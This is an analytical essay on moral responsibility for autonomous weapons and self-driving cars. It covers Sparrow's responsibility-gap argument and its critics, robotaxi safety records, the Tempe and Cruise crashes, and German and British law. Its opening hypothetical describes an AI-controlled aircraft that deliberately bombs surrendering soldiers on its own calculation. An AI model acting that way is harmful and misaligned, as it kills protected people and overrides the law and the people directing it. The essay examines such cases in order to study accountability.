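Suppose an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system recognised the surrender and did not malfunction. It killed the men for a reason, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whom we should try for this war crime.

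1. An army may use a weapon only if people can fittingly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. They cannot fittingly hold the programmers responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does.
3. They cannot fittingly hold the commander responsible for it either.
4. They cannot hold the machine responsible.
5. So an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first step by appealing to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, he says, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. He accepts that accidents occur in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find anyone responsible. He thinks landmines are immoral partly for this reason.

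If the programmers warned the army that an autonomous weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle becomes responsible. More importantly, the weapon learns from experience and makes choices its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks this is reasonable for existing weapons. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions but don't determine them. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander.

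The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that a responsible agent must be one we could punish, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. We could stop a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would not be punishment if the robot did not suffer. A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot was "suffering" because nobody had oiled its gears. Sparrow adds that if we punished a robot and later found it innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. A robot that could suffer in this way would matter morally as much as a human soldier, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would have no moral advantage.

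Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes his own decisions, so the officer who sends him out does not fully control what he does. But the child does not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons will likewise be too independent for us to attribute their acts to anyone else, without having enough moral agency to be responsible themselves.

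Sparrow's argument probably does not cover a machine with a fixed list of protected categories, because he is describing weapons that form and revise something like beliefs and values. When a simpler device kills someone, he says that if anyone is responsible, it is the person who put the device in a position to do so. His argument therefore counts against replacing accountability with programmed sensitivity mainly in machines much more independent than a car that brakes for pedestrians.

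### The adults who arm children

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that some killings leave a responsibility gap like the one Sparrow describes. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler. If their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But Simpson and Müller think child soldiers are a different case. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa, armed them and led them into massacres. Simpson and Müller think Kony and his lieutenants are plainly responsible for those killings. Even an army with a just cause would be negligent if it gave a child a weapon he was not competent to use. They argue that a commander is likewise negligent if he deploys a robot that is not competent to decide whom to kill.

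Sparrow could reply that the commander is responsible for arming the child but not for the murder the child then commits. This reply has some merit, since a father who leaves out a loaded gun that his son then uses to kill someone is guilty of less than murder. But the father still has to answer for the death, and Sparrow's first step requires only that somebody can answer for it.

Sparrow also assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for the act. In *Are robot weapons less responsible than child soldiers?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson gives a counterexample. The American guards who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib were culpable, but so were the people who put them there without proper training or supervision. If the guards' free choices did not excuse their superiors, it is hard to see why a robot's more limited independence should excuse a commander.

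*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* questions the first step as well. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a soldier and nobody is responsible. Engineers can still correct the fault to prevent further harm, and a funeral can still affirm the soldier's worth. Those are two common aims of holding people responsible. But a funeral does not tell his widow why he died, and she may reasonably think the army that killed him owes her an explanation.

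### How much risk to tolerate

Simpson and Müller think Sparrow asks the wrong question. They would assign responsibility for a military robot as people do for a bridge. An engineer must build the bridge to a certain standard, an official must inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If a bridge with a five-tonne limit collapses under a seven-tonne lorry, the driver is responsible. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a product ought to be.

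Robots expose civilians to a risk they did not choose, so the tolerance level also has to be fair. Simpson and Müller consider three policies that would each differently change the risk in a population of 20 million, where everyone starts with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, or about 40 deaths in total.

| | Who faces what risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reduction | Everyone: 1 in 1 million | 20 |
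| Shifted risk | 19 million people: 1 in 19 million; the other million: 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | 10 million people: none; the other 10 million: 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than reducing it equally, but a million people can complain that others became safer at their expense. Nobody can make that complaint about the unequal reduction, because it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think a good military robot would be like the unequal reduction, because it would remove the risk to the soldiers it replaced and lower the risk to enemy civilians. They therefore require that the robot endanger civilians less than an all-human army would, and as little as is technically feasible.

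The comparison assumes the war would happen anyway. If a government starts a war because it can send robots instead of its own citizens, the civilians who die would otherwise have been at peace. Simpson and Müller call this a serious objection and do not claim to have answered it.

Their proposal does not support the claim that programmed sensitivity can replace accountability. They say that if a robot met the required standard and still killed one civilian for every hundred combatants, nobody might be to blame for those deaths. They argue that this gap can be tolerable. A person or company can sometimes owe victims something without being to blame. For example, a company might be justified in selling a malaria drug that it knows makes a few patients hallucinate, and still owe those patients compensation.

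The philosopher Zac Cogley objects in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* that the same reasoning would excuse human soldiers. Suppose an army trains a battalion so well that it endangers civilians less than any before it, and one of its soldiers then commits a war crime. The battalion's record does not excuse him. This seems right, but the soldier is to blame because he understood what he was doing and could have refused. If a weapon can do neither, there may be little to judge beyond its record and the decisions of the people who built and deployed it.

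### Too many people to ask

Daniel Tigard, who thinks people can hold machines responsible in a limited way, also denies that machines create a responsibility gap. As Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke summarize his view, our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. They probably are in the long run, but a family may still not know whom to ask now.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm treats a machine's actions as part of a collaboration that humans supervise. When a self-driving car misjudges a junction, we would look for the people whose job was to monitor and correct it. But this works only if they had a real chance to notice the problem. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer marks each object on his display as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but if he has two seconds and no other information, he is not supervising the computer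 in any useful sense. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke add that if everyone in a collaboration is responsible, nobody may end up answering for what happens. They would hold the user responsible, because they think a machine has no right of its own to act freely and can only borrow its user's. That gives a clear answer, though a car's owner usually knows far less about its weaknesses than the company that sold it.

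In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that the problem is too many responsible people. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would still think badly of the driver if he called it bad luck and drove off. Kiener says the driver owes the parents an answer because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against. He could briefly tell them that he took their child's safety seriously and did his best, but that it was not enough.

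For a self-driving lorry, Kiener suggests looking to the programmers, the testers, the officials who maintain safety standards and the users. The family of the man carrying plywood could therefore demand answers even if nobody had been careless. This reply to Matthias is persuasive, provided that answering means explaining oneself rather than accepting blame. Kiener acknowledges that dealing with so many responsible people is a practical problem. For example, the programmer can refer the family to the testers, who can refer them to the officials.

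### Punishing a robot

Cogley argues that future military robots could themselves deserve blame. He thinks they will need "machine guilt", a state that registers that the robot did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and changes how the robot evaluates similar acts. This state need not be unpleasant. People blame a wrongdoer partly to mark the act as wrong and partly to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot with machine guilt could do wrong and tell its critics that it was changing, so Cogley thinks it could deserve blame for wrongs in the work it was trained to do.

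Cogley concedes that a robot that cannot be harmed cannot, strictly speaking, be punished. But an army could disable or destroy it to condemn what it did. Cogley thinks this could serve the respectable purposes of punishment, such as deterring and teaching others and restoring trust. He thinks that if we would miss only the pleasure of hurting a wrongdoer, we should question that pleasure.

The dead soldiers' relatives may want the deaths to matter to whoever caused them, as they would to a soldier who felt remorse. That wish is not sadistic, even if fulfilling it serves no practical purpose. Machine guilt might make the robot kill fewer people next time, much as a recall fixes faulty brakes, but it would not make the deaths matter to the robot. An army also loses little by destroying a robot it can replace. Cogley himself says that engineers could make the robot correct itself as soon as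 someone told it that it had done wrong, which would make punishing it seem merely ceremonial.

He acknowledges that these robots are a long way off. A weapon that only follows a fixed rule about civilians would lack machine guilt, and he thinks it would be wrong to send it where it has to make moral distinctions. Bryson would not hold even a more advanced robot responsible. She would leave responsibility with operators and commanders, and observes that commanders have fewer scapegoats as robots need less operating.

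### Whom people blame

Sparrow expected people to balk at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a version of his story. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system fully capable of making its own decisions. Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany and analysed the answers of 307, excluding those who rushed, failed an attention test or were not native speakers. Participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

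Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. On average, they rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale, although the Japanese average was not clearly different from the middle. The table gives the differences between the two versions in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. Researchers usually consider a difference of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

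| | Participants | How much more responsible a human pilot seemed than an AI pilot | How much more responsible the general seemed with an AI pilot than with a human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |
| All | 307 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems, although participants held the general more responsible when he sent an AI pilot than when he sent a human one. They still held him less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and the general was about the same in both versions, so in the AI version, some of the responsibility went to an AI that cannot answer for it.

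The participants may have been right about the general's share of the blame. He ordered an attack on a factory, whereas the human pilot deliberately killed men who had surrendered, so the pilot deserves more blame. The participants also judged only one written story, and being asked how responsible the AI pilot was may have encouraged them to think it could be responsible. Kneer and Christen suggest that some of them imagined the machine was malicious or reckless.

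Cogley describes an experiment with a physical robot that had a similar result. Researchers secretly controlled the robot, Robovie, as it refereed a game and insisted that winning players had not won. Afterwards, 65% of the players held Robovie accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable.

Companies and armies could exploit people's readiness to blame robots. Kneer and Christen cite John Danaher's warning that manufacturers and users could do this. After a fatal crash, for example, a manufacturer could announce that its car had made an error of judgement and had since been retrained. Even if both statements were true, the victim's family would not learn from them who had decided that the car was ready for the road. Kneer and Christen also cite a 2022 study in which people who delegated a task to a machine were punished less than people who delegated it to another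 person.

This is a reason for caution about Stahl's quasi-responsibility, which Matthias suggested in *From coder to creator* (2009) as a possible way to handle the gap. By 2023, according to The Irish Times, Matthias was saying that closing it meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Coded and learned categories

How easily people can use a machine to avoid responsibility also depends on where its protected category came from. Matthias contrasts programs that store knowledge as explicit rules, which people can read and correct, with neural networks, which store what they have learned in the strengths of many connections. In 2004, he wrote that people could test a network with examples but could not read what it had learned or see what it had failed to learn. Even now, people cannot read a network's categories as they would a list of rules.

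Suppose a weapon has a coded rule to spare anyone holding a white flag, and it kills a soldier who surrendered by raising his empty hands. Investigators can find the rule and the person who approved it, and ask her why the rule did not cover raised hands. Whether or not she has a good answer, she made the choice and can be expected to defend it.

A second weapon has learned to recognise surrender from 50,000 labelled pictures. It kills a man who raised only one arm because the other was broken. Nobody decided to exclude surrenders like his, so nobody can defend that decision. But people chose the pictures, decided which tests the weapon had to pass, and approved its use in places where wounded men might surrender, and they can answer for those choices.

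The tests are especially important. Suppose the weapon spared all 30 wounded soldiers in a simulation. A weapon that killed one in ten such soldiers would still have about a 4% chance of passing, so the test is good evidence only that the failure rate is below roughly one in ten. If it spared all 3,000 soldiers in a larger test, the testers could be about equally confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, at least for surrenders like those in the simulation. An officer who deployed the weapon knowing it had been tested on only 30 simulated soldiers would bear some responsibility, even though he could not have predicted that it would kill this man. If the weapon keeps learning after the test, the result may no longer apply, and whoever allowed it to keep learning is responsible for that too.

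Matthias's point about trial and error supports this way of assigning responsibility. If a maker knows its machine will make mistakes nobody can list in advance, it has a reason to limit where the machine operates and to monitor it there. A maker that does neither cannot excuse itself by saying it did not expect the particular mistake.

A coded category does not necessarily protect people better than a learned one. The learned category might spare hundreds of surrendering soldiers who have no white flag, and their families would not care that its designers could not state the rule. Many machines combine the two. The makers of Arkin's governor, for example, would have to defend both its written rule about surrender and how they tested the software that recognises a surrender.

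A weapon might kill someone in a way that nobody could have foreseen, even if careful people chose good examples, tested thoroughly and restricted its use. There may then be nobody to blame, as when lightning kills a walker. But people sent the weapon there, and they can still be required to tell the family what they did to try to prevent the death.

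## What each view implies for self-driving cars

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, have driven hundreds of millions of miles in American cities. Their record is the best available test of whether programmed sensitivity to protected categories can replace moral responsibility in how a machine behaves.

### Waymo's record with pedestrians

The latest peer-reviewed comparison concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police records of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Crashes that injured a pedestrian were significantly rarer with Waymo, by 92% according to the company.

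Waymo publishes newer figures on its website, using the same method. By March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles and had 6 crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had about 81 over the same distance. That is one such crash every 37 million miles instead of every 2.7 million, a reduction of 93%. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only six crashes. If we treat the 81 as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 84% to 97%.

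The 81 is an estimate that depends on two adjustments. Waymo assumes that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and it gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Both are reasonable, but an outsider would want to know how much they change the estimate.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made neither adjustment. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, and their paper is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. They read crash reports up to the end of 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Only one of these crashes involved Waymo hitting a pedestrian. That made the pedestrian rate 76% lower than the human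 one, but the confidence interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher, so the result is compatible with no improvement. The cyclist rate, based on three crashes, was slightly higher than the human one and even less certain.

Human drivers in the IIHS data hit about 0.08 pedestrians per million miles, compared with 0.37 in Waymo's benchmark. At the lower rate, human drivers would have hit about 19 pedestrians over the 220.6 million miles Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's cars hit 6, which is still about two-thirds fewer. This calculation is rough because it mixes years and definitions, but it suggests that Waymo's cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and that the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the benchmark.

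These comparisons also leave things out. As Teoh and colleagues point out, the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a person can. The figures exclude motorways, and Waymo's cities have almost no snow. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human drivers' crash risk is higher at night, especially at weekends. If robotaxis drive more at night than other cars do, the comparison may be unfair to them. Neither comparison breaks down the injured pedestrians by age, skin colour or wheelchair use, so uneven detection could go unnoticed. Waymo also supplied the mileage itself. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so we can't assume their cars are equally safe.

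### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and the street lights were on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph and she was more than 100 metres away. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then switched between "other", vehicle and bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was steadily crossing the road. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It never labelled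 her a pedestrian. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to stop the car from braking at false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that delay, the car would only slow gently and sound an alarm for the person in the driver's seat. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at 6 m/s² would have reduced the speed to about 22 mph, which far more pedestrians survive.

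The car detected Herzberg in plenty of time, so better sensors would not have helped. Better labelling might have helped, and so would better rules applied to the same poor labels. The software could have kept her previous positions when her label changed, or allowed for people crossing anywhere. Uber later revised the software and told investigators that, in a simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber was testing its own product, but the result is good evidence that Herzberg could have been saved without giving the car a grasp of harm.

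A driver who understood harm would still have had two advantages. If she could not tell what the shape ahead was, she would have slowed down in case it was a person, whereas the car's uncertainty made it less cautious. She would also have braked even when it was too late to avoid a collision, because being hit at 22 mph is much less bad than being hit at 39. Uber's braking rule depended on whether there would be a collision but not on how badly it would hurt someone.

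The person in the driver's seat, however, did understand all this. Rafaela Vasquez's job was to take over if the car made a mistake, but she had been watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Vasquez answered for her part when she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the people who approved the delay before braking never had to defend it at a criminal trial.

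### The crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive, and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision. The worst errors came after the second one. The software lost track of where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated the car's own position. It classified the crash as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over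 after side impacts to avoid blocking traffic.

Better detection would very probably have prevented the dragging, because the rule was sensible for the type of collision the software mistakenly identified. A more cautious rule would have prevented it too. Cruise soon recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after more types of collision, though under the new rule a stopped car may block an ambulance.

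This crash is a stronger argument for a grasp of harm than Tempe. A driver who had seen a woman thrown towards his bonnet, and then felt a bump, would have worried about her even if he could no longer see her, and would have got out to look for her before moving the car. Exponent also concluded that a human driver would have done better. But some of what the driver knows isn't moral. He knows that people still exist when they are out of sight, and engineers could give a car the same knowledge by forbidding it to move until it has accounted for everyone it detected nearby. Somebody has to think of that rule beforehand, though, whereas the driver could work it out on the spot.

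Cruise's managers did have to answer for how the company handled the crash afterwards. According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permits partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case. Koopman (2024), an engineer who analysed the crash, describes much of the law firm's 109-page investigation as a record of who knew what and who said what to whom. So people answered mainly for concealing the dragging, and the decision to make cars pull over before checking for someone underneath received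 much less attention.

### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. The rule protects children the driver may not be able to see, so a car can break it without coming near anyone.

During the 2025–26 school year, the school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to record Waymo cars breaking this rule. Waymo had updated its software by 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December, but the incidents continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 incidents in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving while its buses were running, and Waymo refused.

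Waymo replied that none of these incidents had led to a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief notes that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Waymo may be right that its cars are safer, but there are vastly more human drivers than robotaxis, so comparing the two totals is of little use without knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus.

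According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a Waymo car stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes how the car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. The software had cautiously stopped, but a person who presumably knew why school buses have stop arms overruled it. Better detection might have made the question unnecessary. A simple rule to stay put near any school bus would also have worked, though it would have caused some delay.

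On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the software update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. The update came early in the period and Waymo's service has grown since, so this does not mean the cars got worse, but the update did not solve the problem. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny, and NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

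On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue of traffic and crossed quickly in front of it. Waymo says that its car detected her as soon as she emerged, braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and caused only minor injuries. The company also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

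That comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been doing 17 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same braking, a car travelling at less than 16 mph (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9) could have stopped before reaching her. The girl might have been somewhere else by then, but the margin was small. It was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, and a careful driver might well have been going more slowly before she appeared. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety leaves that choice of speed to whoever sets its assumptions about hidden pedestrians. NHTSA is examining how the car was meant to behave near schools at such times, and the NTSB was also still investigating the crash in September 2026.

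### Lives that a car may not weigh

In June 2017, an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents an injury to a person. When an accident is unavoidable, the rules prohibit any distinction between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, so a car that could tell a child from a pensioner would still have to treat them the same. The rules also prohibit offsetting one victim against another, although programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. A car must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating the risk.

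A 2021 German law requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

This rules out some responses to real differences in harm. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it can hit either a woman of 80, who would have a 40% chance of dying, or a man of 25, who would have a 10% chance. These numbers are invented, but older people do die more often from the same impact. A car designed to minimise expected deaths would use their ages and hit the man. He could object that the car had picked him out for being young and strong, and German law supports him. Fairness therefore requires the car to be less sensitive to harm than engineers could make it. This fits the Kantian suggestion that a responsible agent must grasp what a person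 is owed as well as what hurts her.

The prohibition still allows a car to slow down more for a small child near the kerb, since this reduces the danger to the child without shifting it to someone else. But a car that gives a child an extra metre of space may pass a cyclist on its other side a metre closer. The German rules on unavoidable accidents give little guidance about such small transfers of risk, which happen far more often than brake failures with two possible victims.

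The Moral Machine, an online survey that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016, drew public attention to the dramatic cases. Participants chose whom a car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. People most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The German commission had already accepted the preference for humans, partly accepted the preference for saving more lives, and rejected the preference for the young.

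The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its participants were volunteers, many of them young men, and the popularity of sparing the young does not make it fair. The survey also relied on the assumption that a car can identify exactly who is in front of it. Uber's car in Tempe could not consistently classify Herzberg as either a vehicle or a bicycle, so ranking people by age would not have changed what happened to her.

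### If avoiding harm is enough

Someone who thinks that avoiding harm is enough should decide whether to allow self-driving cars based only on their measured safety. Waymo would then have a strong case in the places where it now operates. By its own figures, human drivers would have injured about 75 more pedestrians over the same distance, and it would be odd to prefer that outcome because human drivers understand what they are doing.

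But somebody still has to decide what to measure and what result is good enough. The German commission required driverless cars to do less harm on balance than human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. Its safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison. Nobody has yet measured Waymo against that standard over its real mileage, because there are no records of how far careful drivers travel.

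Deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Injury data can show this sooner, provided that cars which cause fewer injuries also cause fewer deaths.

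The school bus violations raise a different difficulty because none of those recorded injured anyone. A regulator who counted only injuries would have had no reason to act until a child was hit. A defender of measured safety can reply that risk counts too, and that regulators should record near misses and broken rules. That is a good reply, but someone has to decide which of these matter, so the regulator needs to understand harm more than the car does. For example, passing a stopped bus and parking ten centimetres too far from the kerb are both violations, but passing the bus is more serious because it could injure a child.

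### If responsibility requires a grasp of harm

On the other view, a self-driving car is not a responsible agent even if it hits very few people, but that is no reason to ban it. People use lifts and aircraft autopilots that understand nothing. A car may be a tool in the same way if people answer for what it does and restrict it to conditions they have good reason to think it can handle. The Tempe and Austin cases also show that putting a person in the driver's seat or at the end of a phone line does not guarantee that they will use what they understand.

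German law imposes restrictions of this kind. A driverless car may operate only in an area the authorities have approved. A human technical supervisor, who does not legally count as the driver, must be able to switch the car off remotely and approve unusual manoeuvres. The manufacturer must show that the car is safe and assess the risk of interference with its electronics. If the car injures someone, its registered keeper is liable even if nobody was careless, and compulsory insurance covers the claim.

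Britain's Act makes a company responsible for how each type of self-driving car drives. This company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must seek authorisation for the car and can be fined or lose the authorisation if the car drives badly. A person in charge of the car but not driving it is immune from prosecution for how it drives, but she must take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under the newer Act, managers can go to prison for withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. That offence might have fitted Cruise's case. In 2025 the government said it aimed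 to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

California relies more on permits. Companies need one from the DMV to run driverless cars, and the DMV can suspend it, as it did with Cruise. Traffic offences were harder to deal with. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, a California law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. An injured pedestrian can sue under the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products. She can argue that a design is defective because its dangers outweigh its benefits, which would give her lawyers a reason to ask who chose a rule and what alternatives that person considered.

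All three systems therefore reject substitution in accountability, because they assign duties to people and companies instead of treating the car's sensitivity as a replacement. But compensation is only part of accountability. A family in Britain could receive a cheque from an insurer within months and still not know why the car failed to stop. The 2024 Act provides for inspectors to investigate such incidents and publish their findings. Because their job is to identify causes rather than establish blame, a family that believes someone should have known better will still have to go to court.

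## What each view implies for autonomous weapons

A self-driving car should avoid everyone in the road, so its software doesn't need to know what a pedestrian was doing earlier. An autonomous weapon is supposed to attack some people and spare others who may look just like them, so its protected category is much harder to detect. Another objection to these weapons, which largely doesn't apply to cars, is that nobody should leave a decision to kill to something that cannot understand what killing is.

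### Who counts as a civilian

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. The Protocol protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Fighters gain protection when they surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one.

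A camera can usually show that someone is a pedestrian, but whether she is a civilian depends on what she is doing, why, and which organisation she belongs to. A shopkeeper who helps to fire a mortar can lose her protection from attack and regain it by going home. Pedestrians also rarely disguise themselves, whereas fighters have good reason to look like civilians, although the law forbids them to pose as civilians in order to kill.

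A classifier could learn that a rifleman who drops his weapon and raises his hands as a drone approaches is surrendering. But he might instead hold the rifle above his head by the barrel, or lie wounded and reach into his jacket for what could be a bandage or a grenade. In 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone by gesturing at its camera, and the pilot dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone. If the drone had been operating without a human watching, his life would have depended on whether its designers had thought of gestures like his.

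A farmer carrying a rifle is a harder case, because he may want it for wolves or thieves. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance that sets three tests for whether an act counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. The act must be likely to cause sufficiently serious harm, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. A farmer who shoots at a cattle thief fails the last test, but he meets all three if he shoots at a passing patrol, even with the same rifle in the same field. A soldier who knew the district might guess that the farmer was guarding his sheep, or might shout to him and see what he did.

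Because an autonomous weapon has no life to lose, its designers could also forbid it to fire unless the farmer fires first. That rule would protect him well, but if the weapon is guarding soldiers, one of them may die before it responds.

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, describes a hypothetical scene in which a mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would recognise that she is afraid and the children are playing, but a machine might register two armed figures and a third running towards it. Better cameras could tell plastic from steel or estimate a child's age, but neither would settle whether the machine should fire, since some children carry real rifles and use them. An army could forbid its weapons to fire at anyone below a certain height, which would spare nearly all children, including a few dangerous ones. This crude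 proxy would err towards sparing people, but it would also give an unscrupulous enemy a reason to arm children.

The rule about doubt is more demanding than it looks, because civilians usually outnumber fighters. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in a village are fighters, and a classifier identifies 95% of them, or 19. The table shows how many civilians it would mislabel as fighters.

| Share of civilians it mislabels | Civilians labelled as fighters | Civilians among all those labelled as fighters |
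|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 72% |
| 1% | About 10 | 34% |
| 0.1% | About 1 | 5% |

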